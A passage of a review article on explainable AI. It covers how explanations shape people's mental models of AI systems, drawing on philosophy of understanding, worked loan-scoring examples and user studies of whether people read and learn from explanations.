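# Can explanations teach people how an AI system works? Testing the depth and durability of understanding

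## Mental models and explanations of AI systems

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that develops ways to tell people why a system produced a given output. Such work predates the term XAI. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a large explanation component (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*). People want explanations for many purposes, such as justifying a decision to the person it affects, catching a system's errors, or learning how the system works. Someone who reads enough explanations may form a working picture of the system, which psychologists call a mental model.

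### What a mental model is

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, used to explain, anticipate and influence it. Gentner (2002), in *Mental Models, Psychology of*, illustrates the idea with home heating. In interviews, Willett Kempton found that some people think of a thermostat as a valve, like a gas pedal, so that a higher setting makes the furnace work harder. Others think of it as a threshold that sets the target temperature while the furnace runs at a constant rate, which is how most household systems work. Kempton then examined thermostat records that another researcher had collected from homes. Some families changed the setting twice a day, as the threshold model would suggest. Others constantly pushed it up and down, an expensive habit that makes sense only under the valve model. All these families could operate a thermostat, but some apparently misunderstood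 how it worked.

*Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) traces the idea of mental models to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to predict events and guide action. Craik's example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of shafts and gears that forecast the tides but looked nothing like the sea or the moon. Philip Johnson-Laird later developed a separate theory that people understand language and draw inferences by building a model of the situation the words describe and checking what holds in it. Those models are temporary and held in working memory. Gentner notes that research on how people understand devices deals with longer-lasting knowledge. A user of an AI system would need to acquire this longer-lasting kind.

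The standard text on mental models of devices is *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a 1983 chapter by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. It distinguishes the target system, the conceptual model (an accurate account that designers or teachers prepare) and the mental model that the user actually has. Norman watched people work through arithmetic problems on pocket calculators. They pressed the CLEAR key several times even on machines that did not need clearing, because one rule for every calculator was easier than remembering which was which. He concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people forget the details of a system they have not used for a while, and that they mix up similar devices. People's confidence was a poor guide to what they knew, since they often doubted knowledge that was correct. (The opposite error, thinking one understands a mechanism better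 than one does, is called the "illusion of explanatory depth".) Still, Norman held that people must be able to run a mental model in their heads to predict what the system will do.

Researchers applied the idea of mental models to software and then to AI, and it became less precise. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 empirical studies that tried to elicit people's mental models of AI systems. They found that the concept was fragmented and that researchers chose methods based more on the type of system and the habits of their research community than on any theory. Definitions also differ. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) equates a mental model with knowledge of the system's capabilities and limitations, including the boundaries of its errors. By that standard, a traveller who knows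 that a translation app garbles street names has part of a good mental model, even without knowing why.

### Knowing how to use a system and knowing how it works

The traveller has what researchers call a functional mental model, which is knowledge of how to use a system. A structural mental model also includes how and why the system produces its outputs. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) examined this distinction in an experiment with an internet radio service that recommended music. All participants had a 15-minute lesson on how to use the service, and half had another 15 minutes on how it worked internally, such as how it judged two artists to be similar. The researchers expected the extra knowledge to matter most when the recommendations went wrong, because fixing them may require concepts that a purely functional model lacks.

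*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) applies the same pair of terms to large language models. Gaps at either level can be harmful. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in .gitignore, which lists files for version-control software to ignore. The agent may be able to read them, so the programmer may unknowingly send confidential data to an outside company.

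However, a structural model, meaning an understanding of how a system works, does not guarantee that people will use the system better. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant in which the researchers had planted faulty suggestions. Participants who had watched a video on how the assistant worked (the structural group) understood it better than those who had seen only how to use it (the functional group), but wrote letters with more grammatical errors. The researchers suspect that the structural group trusted the assistant too much. The direction of the effect is far from settled, because in an earlier pilot with eight people, faulty text appeared in 11% of the suggestions the structural group accepted and 22% of those the functional group accepted. But the experiment shows why good performance on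 a task cannot be used as a measure of understanding.

Mental models also vary in soundness and completeness, two terms from formal logic. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) calls an explanation sound to the extent that what it contains is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it covers all of the system ("the whole truth"). The researchers varied the two separately in explanations of a music recommender, which chose songs with 100 decision trees, or branching sequences of yes-or-no questions. The soundest explanation showed a sample of the real trees, and the least sound replaced them with a single question about a single feature. To change completeness, the researchers showed more or fewer of the listeners whose tastes had shaped the choice, and added or left out an overview of the whole process. A person's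 mental model can likewise be sound but incomplete, if they know only a few true things about a system, or broad but partly wrong.

### One loan decision, explained six ways

An imaginary lender uses a system that scores loan applicants. It gives one point for each €100 of monthly income, subtracts four points for each late payment in the past two years and one point for each €1,000 of existing debt, and approves anyone with at least 20 points. An applicant who earns €2,800, has one late payment and owes €6,000 gets 28 − 4 − 6 = 18 points, so the system refuses the loan. Real credit models are rarely this simple, but because we know this formula, we can check each explanation against it.

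| Kind of explanation | What the applicant might read or hear |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Compared with the average applicant, income lowered your score by 4 points, late payments by 2 and debt by 1. |
| Counterfactual statement | With a monthly income of €3,000, you would have received the loan. |
| Similar example | An earlier applicant with an income of €2,900, one late payment and €7,000 of debt also got a refusal. |
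| Rule | The system refuses everyone who earns under €3,000, has at least one late payment and owes €6,000 or more. |
| Tutorial on the whole system | A lesson on the three inputs, the points for each and the 20-point line, with practice cases. |
| Self-explanation | "I turned this application down because the income leaves little room for repayments on top of the existing debt." |

Feature attribution needs a point of comparison. Here the average applicant earns €3,200, has 0.5 late payments and owes €5,000, and the average score is 25. The three amounts in the table add up to the seven-point gap between this applicant's score and that average. SHAP, a common attribution method, uses a formula from game theory to divide such a gap among the features. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the system's behaviour around the case and reports that model's weights. For complex systems,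 both methods usually give estimates, and Martens and colleagues warn that two SHAP runs on the same decision can identify different features as important.

The counterfactual statement gives the applicant something to aim for, but other counterfactuals would have been equally true. The lender would also have approved the application if the applicant had €2,000 less debt or a clean payment record. With the similar example, the applicant has to work out which similarities matter. The self-explanation requires replacing the lender's formula with a language model that reads the file and decides. The same model then generates the explanation, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that this text matches the computation behind the refusal.

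Most of these explanations are local, meaning they explain one decision. The tutorial is global, because it covers how the system decides in general. A rule falls in between, since it applies to everyone who meets its conditions but not to anyone else. A self-explanation can be local or global, depending on what the user asks. In *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021) observe that global explanation is harder, since anyone who can explain every decision can also explain a single one. They add that openness alone is not enough, because a statistical model with 1,000 inputs and hundreds of interactions may be fully open to inspection and still mean nothing to most readers. They therefore insist on asking for whom an explanation is understandable.

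Readers have to generalise from local explanations themselves, and they can get it wrong. The rule in the table is sound, because nobody who meets all three conditions can reach 20 points. Someone who remembers only that "the system refuses people who earn under €3,000" has an unsound version of the rule, because an applicant with €2,500 a month, no debts and no late payments gets 25 points and the loan.

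### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the system actually reached its output, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit refusal explained by "employment stability" when the model doesn't use it. Most applicants would accept this explanation because lenders do care about steady jobs, and they would come away with a false belief about the system. Conversely, if a system relies on something odd, a faithful explanation will sound odd too, and those may be the cases in which people most need one.

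Faithfulness is close to soundness, and a faithful explanation, like a sound one, can still mislead by omission. In another of their examples, a lender truthfully tells a woman who was refused a loan that she would have been approved with a combination of higher income, longer time in her job and a smaller loan. The lender deliberately doesn't tell her that she would also have been approved if she had been a man.

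### Reading the screen, learning the task, learning the system

Martens and colleagues stress that "Why did the system deny me credit?" and "Why am I not creditworthy?" are different questions, because a system can predict well from stand-ins for the real causes. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) formalise this difference in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. The function *f* maps each case to the true answer, here whether the applicant would repay, and the function *g* maps each case to the system's output. The system errs wherever *f* and *g* disagree. A person has an approximation of each function, and one can measure understanding by how closely the approximation matches the original. The researchers examined 32 studies of explanations, and every quantitative behavioural measure of understanding they knew of concerned *f*, *g* or the errors.

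Knowledge of *f* is task knowledge, and knowledge of *g* is system knowledge. Loan officers mainly want task knowledge, to make better decisions, while a rejected applicant who hopes to appeal may care more about system knowledge. *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (Holstein and Satzger, 2025) similarly distinguishes a person's model of the domain from their model of how the AI processes information. A person can have either kind of knowledge without the other. An officer may learn from a system's explanations that late payers often default, but have no idea how many points the system deducts for a late payment. An applicant may know that it deducts four points without knowing whether late payers often default.

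In practice they are easy to confuse, because a good system is usually right, and when it is right, *f* and *g* agree. An experienced lender could guess most of a credit model's outputs before learning anything about it.

A person can also answer correctly without either kind of knowledge, by repeating the system's decision when it is displayed or an explanation gives it away. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which correct AI advice made people about 25 percentage points more accurate, while wrong advice made them about 15 points less accurate. Many participants seem to have copied the AI's answer. The same paper reports a finding by Buçinca and colleagues that explanations contrasting the right answer with a likely misconception improved the decisions people later made without the AI. Because the measure was the quality of people's own decisions,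 the result shows that they learned about the task, but not whether they learned more about the AI.

Only system knowledge is a mental model of the AI, and it can be observed only after the explanation is removed or in a new case without one. The applicant in the example can correctly say that €3,000 a month would have been enough while the counterfactual statement is visible. The applicant could then be asked, without the statement, about someone who earns €3,100, has two late payments and owes €5,000. An applicant who thought €3,000 was the cutoff will predict approval, but the system gives this person 18 points and refuses the loan.

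## What deep understanding of an AI system would consist of

An applicant who learns that €3,000 a month would have been enough for a loan knows one fact about the lender's system but does not yet understand the system. Researchers disagree about what more understanding would take. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four existing definitions of an explanation and proposes a combined one, in which an explanation is information that contributes to a person's understanding of something. The combined definition does not specify what people must be able to do, or have in mind, to count as understanding it.

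### Understanding as six groups of abilities

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, define understanding by what it enables a person to do. They wanted a definition that several disciplines could accept and that experiments could test, and experimenters can observe what people do but not what they think. Philosophers, psychologists and education researchers had proposed many abilities as signs of understanding. Speith and colleagues sorted these into six clusters and illustrated them with an AI system that ranks job applicants, including a woman named April.

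| Ability | What the person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Grasp what an output or other information means | The hiring manager sees that the system puts April tenth. |
| Assessing | Judge correctly when an output, or something else about the system, is inadequate | April works out whether her rejection was appropriate. |
| Predicting | Anticipate what the system will do with a given input | A job consultant expects the system to rank April highly. |
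| Intervening | Act on the system to reach a goal | April adds details that she knows will raise her rank, or a developer changes the model to make it fairer. |
| Explaining | Give the causes of an output, or describe the parts of the system and how they interact | Someone names education as an influential input, or describes the whole decision tree. |
| Designing | Specify the parts, how they fit together and how they produce suitable outputs | A developer plans a system that meets set standards of accuracy and fairness. |

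They draw the clusters as a pyramid, ordered by how much a person usually needs to know. Recognising is at the bottom, designing is at the top, and intervening and explaining share a level. The manager only has to read the ranking to follow it. Judging the ranking takes more knowledge, though sometimes not much more, since anyone can see that a system is flawed if it labels a photo of a person as a gorilla. Predicting requires experience with the particular system, but people can get this by watching inputs and outputs, without knowing what happens in between. To intervene, they have to reason backwards from the result they want, so they usually need to know which inputs or parts make a difference. Explaining requires similar knowledge and the ability to put it into words, but not the technical skill to change anything. A complete explanation of every part and interaction would amount to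 a design. Training a neural network doesn't count as designing in this sense, because the developer doesn't specify how the trained network works.

Speith and colleagues say only that the higher abilities "tend to be more demanding". Checking whether one decision relied on a protected attribute, such as sex, may be easier than checking whether the system as a whole is fair. People can also have a higher ability without a lower one. Someone who can explain how a system reached an output may not know enough about the subject to tell whether the output was appropriate.

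The position of assessing seems especially doubtful. Speith and colleagues put it second from the bottom of their pyramid, but they relate it to "evaluating", the fifth of six levels in the revised version of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of what students learn to do. Each position fits some questions. Common sense is enough to notice an absurd label, but recognising an unfair lending policy may take some statistics and law. Critique is harder still because it means judging correctly both when an output or the reasoning behind it is inadequate and why.

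Speith and colleagues don't think explanations should always aim for the top of the pyramid. April may only need to assess her own rejection. An auditor has to assess the system's overall statistics and predict whether its outputs will stay fair, and a developer repairing an unfair system has to be able to intervene. Speith and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested designing.

One objection to their account is that people can appear to have an ability without understanding anything. They might repeat an explanation word for word, or guess correctly because the system has only two possible outputs. Speith and colleagues reply that parroting doesn't count as explaining, nor lucky guessing as predicting. They suggest that experimenters ask people to reword the explanation and to make predictions about a range of counterfactual cases. They also reject self-reports, because people can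 feel they understand a system when they don't. The opposite objection is that someone could understand a system but lack, say, the language skills to explain it. Speith and colleagues accept that abilities may not capture the whole concept of understanding, and defend their account as useful rather than as a full definition.

### What philosophers mean by understanding

In *Understanding*, Grimm (2009) thinks that understanding why something happened includes being able to answer what-if questions about it. He imagines a woman in a coffee shop whose knee knocks the table and spills her coffee. Someone who hears about this from a reliable witness knows why the coffee spilled, but might not be able to say whether a harder knock would also have spilled it, or whether it would have spilled without any knock. To "grasp" how a system works, in Grimm's sense, is to be able to anticipate how changes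 in one part will or won't affect another.

Most people who read an explanation of an AI decision are told a fact, such as that late payments lowered a score, but they may not be able to use it. The philosopher Alison Hills similarly connects understanding why something is so with what a person can do. As Speith and colleagues summarise her view, someone who understands why a company rejected a job applicant can follow an explanation, give one in their own words and draw conclusions about relevantly similar cases.

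de Regt, in *Scientific understanding*, identifies understanding with the ability to use a theory to generate predictions of a system's behaviour. The theory must be intelligible, which means that scientists see in it qualities that help them build models of the phenomena, but it doesn't have to be true. His argument is that scientists often gain understanding from models that are unrealistic or even fictional. He also separates understanding from the feeling of having understood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), he argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient.

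*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) defends methods such as LIME on similar grounds. LIME's simple model works differently from the system it explains and sometimes gives different outputs, so critics say it offers rationalisations instead of explanations. Fleisher replies that idealised scientific models also misrepresent their subjects, but scientists still learn from them.

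However, some false pictures do prevent understanding. Grimm's coffee shop example also includes a shaman. People have always humoured him, so he believes that he spilled the coffee by willing it. His story fits everything else he believes, and he can use it to answer what-if questions, such as by saying that the coffee would have stayed in the cup if he hadn't willed it to spill. Grimm says that the shaman has subjective understanding, but that objective understanding also requires a more or less correct picture. Fluent answers about an AI system are therefore not enough, and someone has to check them against the system.

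Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding consists of having a mental representation or an ability. Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, holds that to understand something is to have a mental representation of it that one could manipulate in useful ways, which is close to the idea of a mental model. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, follows Wittgenstein in treating understanding as an ability, which people show by controlling, predicting or explaining a thing. He accepts that an inner model may cause this ability, but argues that people judge each other's understanding by performance and would have to judge whether an inner model is correct in the same way.

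Experiments often can't distinguish the two views, because researchers can observe only performance. The views differ over people who rely on aids. A loan officer with a good chart of the system may control the system very well while remembering little about it. Ylikoski, who stresses how much scientists depend on representations outside their heads, has less reason than Wilkenfeld to deny that this officer understands the system.

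Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science*, objects that having an ability is not enough for understanding. Seeing is an ability, but people with perfect eyesight don't understand anything that people with slightly weaker eyesight don't. An expert who can find a tumour in an X-ray does understand something, because that takes a skill the expert has learned and can control. Stuart therefore holds that people understand a system only if they have the skills to manipulate it successfully to reach their goals and are responsible for having acquired those skills.

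Stuart is writing about scientists who use AI, but his distinction is also useful for people who read explanations of it. A user who copies an answer from the screen is using an ability to read that the explanation did not teach. The demand for responsibility seems less relevant. If two people can predict and correct a system equally well, the one who learned it with less effort does not seem to understand it less. Stuart allows for a lesser kind of understanding in very easy tasks, such as learning a new traffic sign. He also leaves open whether people must recognise that they have the skill. Norman's calculator users often doubted knowledge that was correct, so they might meet his definition only if it does not require this recognition.

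### Whether prediction is enough

Colin and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict the output of image classifiers, in a paper titled *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Read literally, the title makes prediction necessary for understanding, but it allows that someone could predict a system well and still not understand it. Researchers who use prediction as the only test of understanding must also assume that prediction is sufficient. Such a test is appealing because the system's own output is the right answer to every question, so nobody has to judge the quality of an explanation.

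Sokol and Flach (2021) argue in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* that a person can observe a transparent process and replicate it without understanding what lies behind it. For example, people can predict perfectly what a light switch will do without knowing anything about electrical circuits. Sokol and Flach also cite work by Bell and colleagues on how decision tree diagrams mislead people without technical training into thinking that the first question in the tree is about the most important feature. Someone with this false belief could still trace any case through the diagram to the right output.

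Others doubt that understanding even requires prediction. Ylikoski calls prediction "just one criterion" of understanding and notes that people can predict a thing without being able to state what they know about it. Hubert and Malfatti argue in *Towards Ideal Understanding* that it is unreasonable to require novel predictions even for the highest conceivable understanding of a phenomenon. Both works are about understanding the world in general. But people usually want to know what an AI system will do next, so a complete failure to predict it would be harder to excuse.

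### A lender that decides by postcode

Suppose that another lender's system looks only at postcodes. It approves everyone from the north of a city and refuses everyone from the south. Past default, meaning a failure to repay an earlier loan, has no effect on the decision, but it matches the postcode in 90% of applicants. A user who has watched the system for some time believes that it refuses people with a past default and approves everyone else. With 1,000 applicants, half of them from each area, the numbers might look like this:

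| Applicants | Number | System's decision | User's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, no default | 450 | Approve | Approve |
| North, past default | 50 | Approve | Refuse |
| South, no default | 50 | Refuse | Approve |
| South, past default | 450 | Refuse | Refuse |

The user predicts 900 of the 1,000 decisions correctly. In a test with ten randomly chosen applicants, this user has about a 35% chance of making no mistakes (0.9 to the tenth power).

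What-if questions give the opposite result. When we ask whether the decision would change if the applicant lived in the other half of the city but had the same credit history, the user says no, but the system's decision changes. If we instead change the applicant's default record and keep the postcode the same, the user expects a different decision and the system makes the same one. The user gets both questions wrong for all 1,000 applicants, but is right every time when the postcode and default record change together. Among ordinary applicants they usually do vary together, so it would be easy to dismiss the exceptions as noise.

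If we ask what the new decision would be, instead of whether the decision would change, the user gets the right answer for the 100 applicants whose postcode and record don't match. This is because the user's error about the original decision cancels out their error about whether it would change.

The false belief would also lead the user to advise a refused applicant from the south to build up a clean record, which would make no difference. The user would judge the system fair, because refusing people who haven't repaid earlier loans seems reasonable. But the system is refusing 50 people with clean records because of where they live, and approving 50 people who have defaulted.

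Something similar has happened with real systems. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that identified pictures of horses by a copyright watermark that often appeared on them. Someone who wrongly thought the classifier identified the horses by their appearance could still have predicted many of its answers.

Whether the user with the false belief understands the lender's system depends on the standard applied. *Muddy understanding*, a later paper by Wilkenfeld (2017), treats accuracy and ability as separate standards for judging understanding, and this user does well on ordinary predictions but badly on accuracy. *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests* doesn't require accuracy, only that people can use their picture of the world to serve the interests that matter in the context. By that standard,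 a broker who only wants to guess which clients will get loans may understand the system well enough, but an auditor with the same belief does not. Fleisher's defence of idealised models offers little support for saying that this user understands the system. An idealisation can leave out or distort details, but this user is wrong about the only input that affects the decision.

Someone who thinks prediction is enough could reply that the test was too easy. If all four kinds of applicant were equally common, the user would get only 50% right, which is no better than chance. Ylikoski's account includes predictions about counterfactual situations, and he measures understanding partly by the range of circumstances a person's predictions cover. Accurate predictions across unusual and altered cases are much better evidence of understanding than a high score on ordinary ones. Depth in this sense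 means predicting accurately in more kinds of case, and someone can gain it without moving up the pyramid.

### People with one ability and not another

A second user knows the postcode rule, predicts every decision, answers every what-if question correctly and could write the program in one line. But they see nothing wrong with it, because it hasn't occurred to them that a postcode can stand in for ethnicity or income. They have all the abilities that Speith and colleagues place above assessing, but they can't assess the system. One could say that they understand the system completely but lack knowledge of lending and discrimination.

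In the reverse case, a loan officer reads the file of an applicant from the south with a good income and no defaults, and correctly says that the refusal was a mistake. The officer does not know what caused it and could only guess at the next decision. This judgement rests on task knowledge, and the officer could have judged a human colleague's decision just as well. The result of a fault-finding test therefore depends on people's knowledge of the subject as well as their mental model of the AI. It becomes a better test of system knowledge if people must also say why the system went wrong, because the officer could not do that without discovering the postcode rule.

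Suppose the lender switches to 100 decision trees, like the music recommender that Kulesza and colleagues used, and each tree votes on the loan. A third user can correctly explain that each tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to reach one vote, and that the majority decides. But this user can't work out the decision for a new applicant, which would mean answering 1,000 questions if each tree used ten. Speith and colleagues would call the user's description a partial explanation. According to Colin and colleagues' title, this person doesn't understand the system, but that seems too harsh. The user knows, for instance, that changing one tree's vote can't reverse a 60–40 decision.

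A clerk with a printout of all 100 trees could calculate every decision correctly without knowing what kinds of people the lender tends to refuse. Similarly, Fleisher says that developers of neural networks know how the units work, how they connect and which algorithm trained them, but in some sense still don't know why the network does what it does. Sokol and Flach make a similar point about a single decision tree. A diagram of a small tree can explain its decisions to someone who knows how to read it, but as the tree grows, many people can no longer reason about the diagram, even though it is still complete. Sokol and Flach suggest having an algorithm do part of the reasoning, such as searching the tree for a similar case with a different outcome.

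## How an explanation changes a person's picture of the system

An explanation improves a person's mental model only if the person pays attention to it, interprets it correctly, generalises from the case it describes to other cases, and reconciles the result with what they already believe. Neither completeness nor brevity guarantees this, because people may be unable to follow a full printout of a system's decision trees and may not read even a one-line explanation. The applicant who earned €2,800 could fail at any of the four steps. They might skip the explanation because they only want to know about the loan. They might take "With a monthly income of €3,000, you would have received the loan" to mean that only income counts, or never ask what it implies for other applicants. Or they might dismiss it because they are sure that the lender dislikes people their age.

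### Whether people read explanations

Researchers often assume that participants in their experiments read the explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) assumed this when they set out to compare several formats in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*. They asked people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. In each of 15 cases, participants looked at a student's grades, credits and background and made a first choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. One group saw no explanation. The others saw how much each feature had mattered, shown as highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or text.

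In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, to catch careless participants. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. In 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

The 87% probably exaggerates the problem. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where everyone's first choice was correct and the AI agreed with it, so nobody had much reason to read on. Spillner and colleagues later thought they had hidden it too well. But the decision times suggest that people do read selectively. Participants took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Selective reading is sensible for someone who just wants to get the case right, but it is a poor way to learn about a system. The horse classifier often gave the expected answer by relying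 on a copyright watermark, and someone who reads explanations only when an answer surprises them could easily miss this.

Participants who made their final choice in less than two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than 20 seconds, perhaps because people spent longer on harder cases. Overall, accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, so people could improve by glancing at its suggestion without learning anything about how it worked.

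Spending more time reading an explanation didn't necessarily help. Participants spent the most time on the text explanations, which were also very persuasive to people with no experience of AI. When the AI disagreed with these people, they switched to its answer in 76.7% of cases where it was right and 73.3% of cases where it was wrong.

Explanations can also draw attention away from the case being decided. In an eye-tracking test in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants looked relatively more at the AI's advice and less intensely at the shift plan when the advice came with explanations. The paper suggests that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan visually. But people who check less have fewer chances to notice where the system goes wrong.

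### Explanations that people need to reach an answer

People may read an explanation more carefully if they can't get the answer any other way. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested this in three experiments on nutrition. Participants chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants met each of eight facts three times: in a pre-test, in a question where they might get help, and in a post-test without help.

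The help came from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant. It was always right, although the instructions warned that it might not be. Each experiment tested one way of presenting this help:

- In the first experiment, participants saw a recommendation and an explanation before they answered.
- In the second, they answered first, then saw both and could change their answer.
- In the third, they saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer themselves.

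All three experiments also had two conditions without AI. With minimal feedback, participants found out only whether their answer was right. With explanation feedback, they also read a short explanation after answering.

Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement as normalised change, which is the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved. If *p* is the person's proportion of correct answers in the pre-test and *q* is the proportion later, the normalised change *c* is:

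- *c* = (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*) if *q* is higher than *p*
- *c* = (*q* − *p*) / *p* if *q* is lower than *p*
- *c* = 0 if they are equal

Someone who goes from 50% to 75% scores 0.5, and so does someone who goes from 80% to 90%, because both have closed half the gap to a perfect score. A fall from 50% to 25% gives −0.5. When *q* comes from the questions with help, the formula gives the immediate benefit. When it comes from the post-test, it gives the learning. The averages were:

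| AI design | Immediate benefit with AI | Learning with AI | Learning with explanation feedback | Learning with minimal feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation (251 people) | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.325 | 0.189 |
| Own answer first, then both (268 people) | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.354 | 0.157 |
| Explanation only (221 people) | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.320 | 0.138 |

All three designs helped people while the AI was available, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them significantly more than minimal feedback did. People did learn from the same explanations when they received them as feedback, so the content of the explanations can't account for the difference. Gajos and Mamykina think people who saw a recommendation had no need to engage with the explanation. The researchers had expected the second design to work too, and suspect that participants accepted or rejected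 the AI's answer without thinking through the reasons.

No experiment compared the three AI designs directly. Most participants in the third experiment were paid workers, while most in the first two were unpaid volunteers. This probably doesn't explain the difference in results, because Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with only volunteers and reached the same conclusions. The screen layout may have contributed, since green arrows pointed to the explanation in the third experiment but to the recommended answer in the other two. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanation-only design (0.388) than people who enjoy it less (0.255).

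Participants learned about the task, namely which foods contain fat, but nobody tested what they knew about the Meal Assistant. The experiments therefore show when people absorb the content of an explanation, which they would also have to do to learn about a system. They don't show that anyone formed a better mental model of an AI.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) offers some further support for the importance of effort. In the experiment, 124 people solved logic puzzles for one point each, and some could give up a fraction of a point to have an AI reveal part of the solution. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help gained more skill. How often they asked made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for effort and initial ability. But participants chose how long to work alone, so those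 who persisted may have differed in other ways. Here too, the knowledge people gained was about the task, and the AI gave answers without explanations.

### Reading too much into an explanation

Even people who read an explanation closely can draw the wrong conclusions. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of models that predicted disease risk. The researchers chose simple models so that every explanation would be accurate. Participants judged two statements about each explanation, which they could look at while they answered. The explanation showed whether one statement was true or false but didn't settle the other, for which the correct response was "cannot infer".

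One explanation was a chart of how a person's predicted risk would change with two measurements, such as glucose and body mass index. With this chart, 85% of participants correctly judged the statement that the chart could settle. But most also thought it showed whether these were the two most influential measurements, though the researchers had picked them at random from those the model used.

| Explanation | Correct about what it settled |
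|---|---|
| Chart of two measurements | 85% |
| Overall importance of each measurement | 68% |
| Counterfactual statement | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

Counterfactual statements were harder to understand than the chart but less misleading. Even so, only 39% of participants recognised which questions the counterfactual left unanswered, and fewer did so with the other explanations.

For two of the four kinds of explanation, participants who over-interpreted the explanation were significantly more confident than those who recognised its limits. The test format may have caused some of the errors, because people taking a quiz tend to expect the material to contain the answer. But readers of real explanations don't usually get a "cannot infer" option to remind them that information may be missing.

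### How much to explain

Explaining more of the system might prevent wrong guesses. Kulesza and colleagues tested this in their 2013 experiment with the music recommender by varying how sound and how complete the explanations were. They gave 17 people without a computer science background up to eight recommended songs, with explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked why the system had chosen it. Each person's score, on a scale from 0 to 10, was based on the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones.

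Three of the four highest scores came from the group given the soundest and most complete explanations, and only people in that group correctly described how the system chose songs. Most people in the group given moderate detail had some of the lowest scores. The researchers had expected moderate detail to work best, because they thought the fullest explanations would overwhelm people.

Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. People given more complete explanations named more of the features the system used and fewer that it didn't. The group that saw samples of the real decision trees but no overview of the process had some of the worst scores. Near the end, one member of that group said she was still trying to understand the sheet about each song.

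Oversimplifying caused a different problem. Some people saw a complete overview, but the reason given for each song came from a model with a single feature. One of them couldn't understand why the explanations kept mentioning only loudness. This group trusted its explanations the least, although its average score was the second highest.

The best score was only 8.4. Every participant at some point assumed that the system used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although they all had a full list of its inputs. They presumably relied on what they notice in music. Each group had only four or five people, so these results are suggestive at best. Participants also had the sheets in front of them during the interviews, so the scores partly measured how well they could use the explanations, not just what they had learned.

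### From single decisions to the whole system

Participants in Kulesza and colleagues' experiment mostly used the sheets about particular songs and rarely the general overview. Outside experiments, too, people mostly see one decision at a time and have to find the pattern themselves. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) studied when people succeed at this in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*. They showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, with no explanation. Participants then predicted which of two new posts the same algorithm would rank higher.

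People predicted well when the algorithm ranked posts by a concept that they knew, that formed a single idea, and that they would have applied in much the same way. When any of these conditions failed, their accuracy was close to chance. The complexity of the computation mattered much less. People could predict some rankings made by large language models, but they could not predict some made by merely counting terms.

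People seem to generalise from examples mainly by recognising a concept they already have. When the conditions hold, they can predict the system by asking how they would rank the posts themselves. This would make the imaginary lender's formula hard to work out from a series of decisions, because points for income, debt and late payments don't form one familiar concept. An explanation could supply the rule, but Popowski and colleagues didn't test whether people would then apply it correctly.

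### First impressions and existing beliefs

The examples people see first also affect what they conclude. In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022), students used an AI system that recognised activities in cooking videos to help them check whether kitchen staff followed rules such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". Four of the rules involved things the system recognised well, and four exposed its weaknesses. Everyone worked through all eight, but about half started with the strengths and the rest with the weaknesses. About half of each group also saw explanations, which showed the video segments behind an answer and what the system had detected in them.

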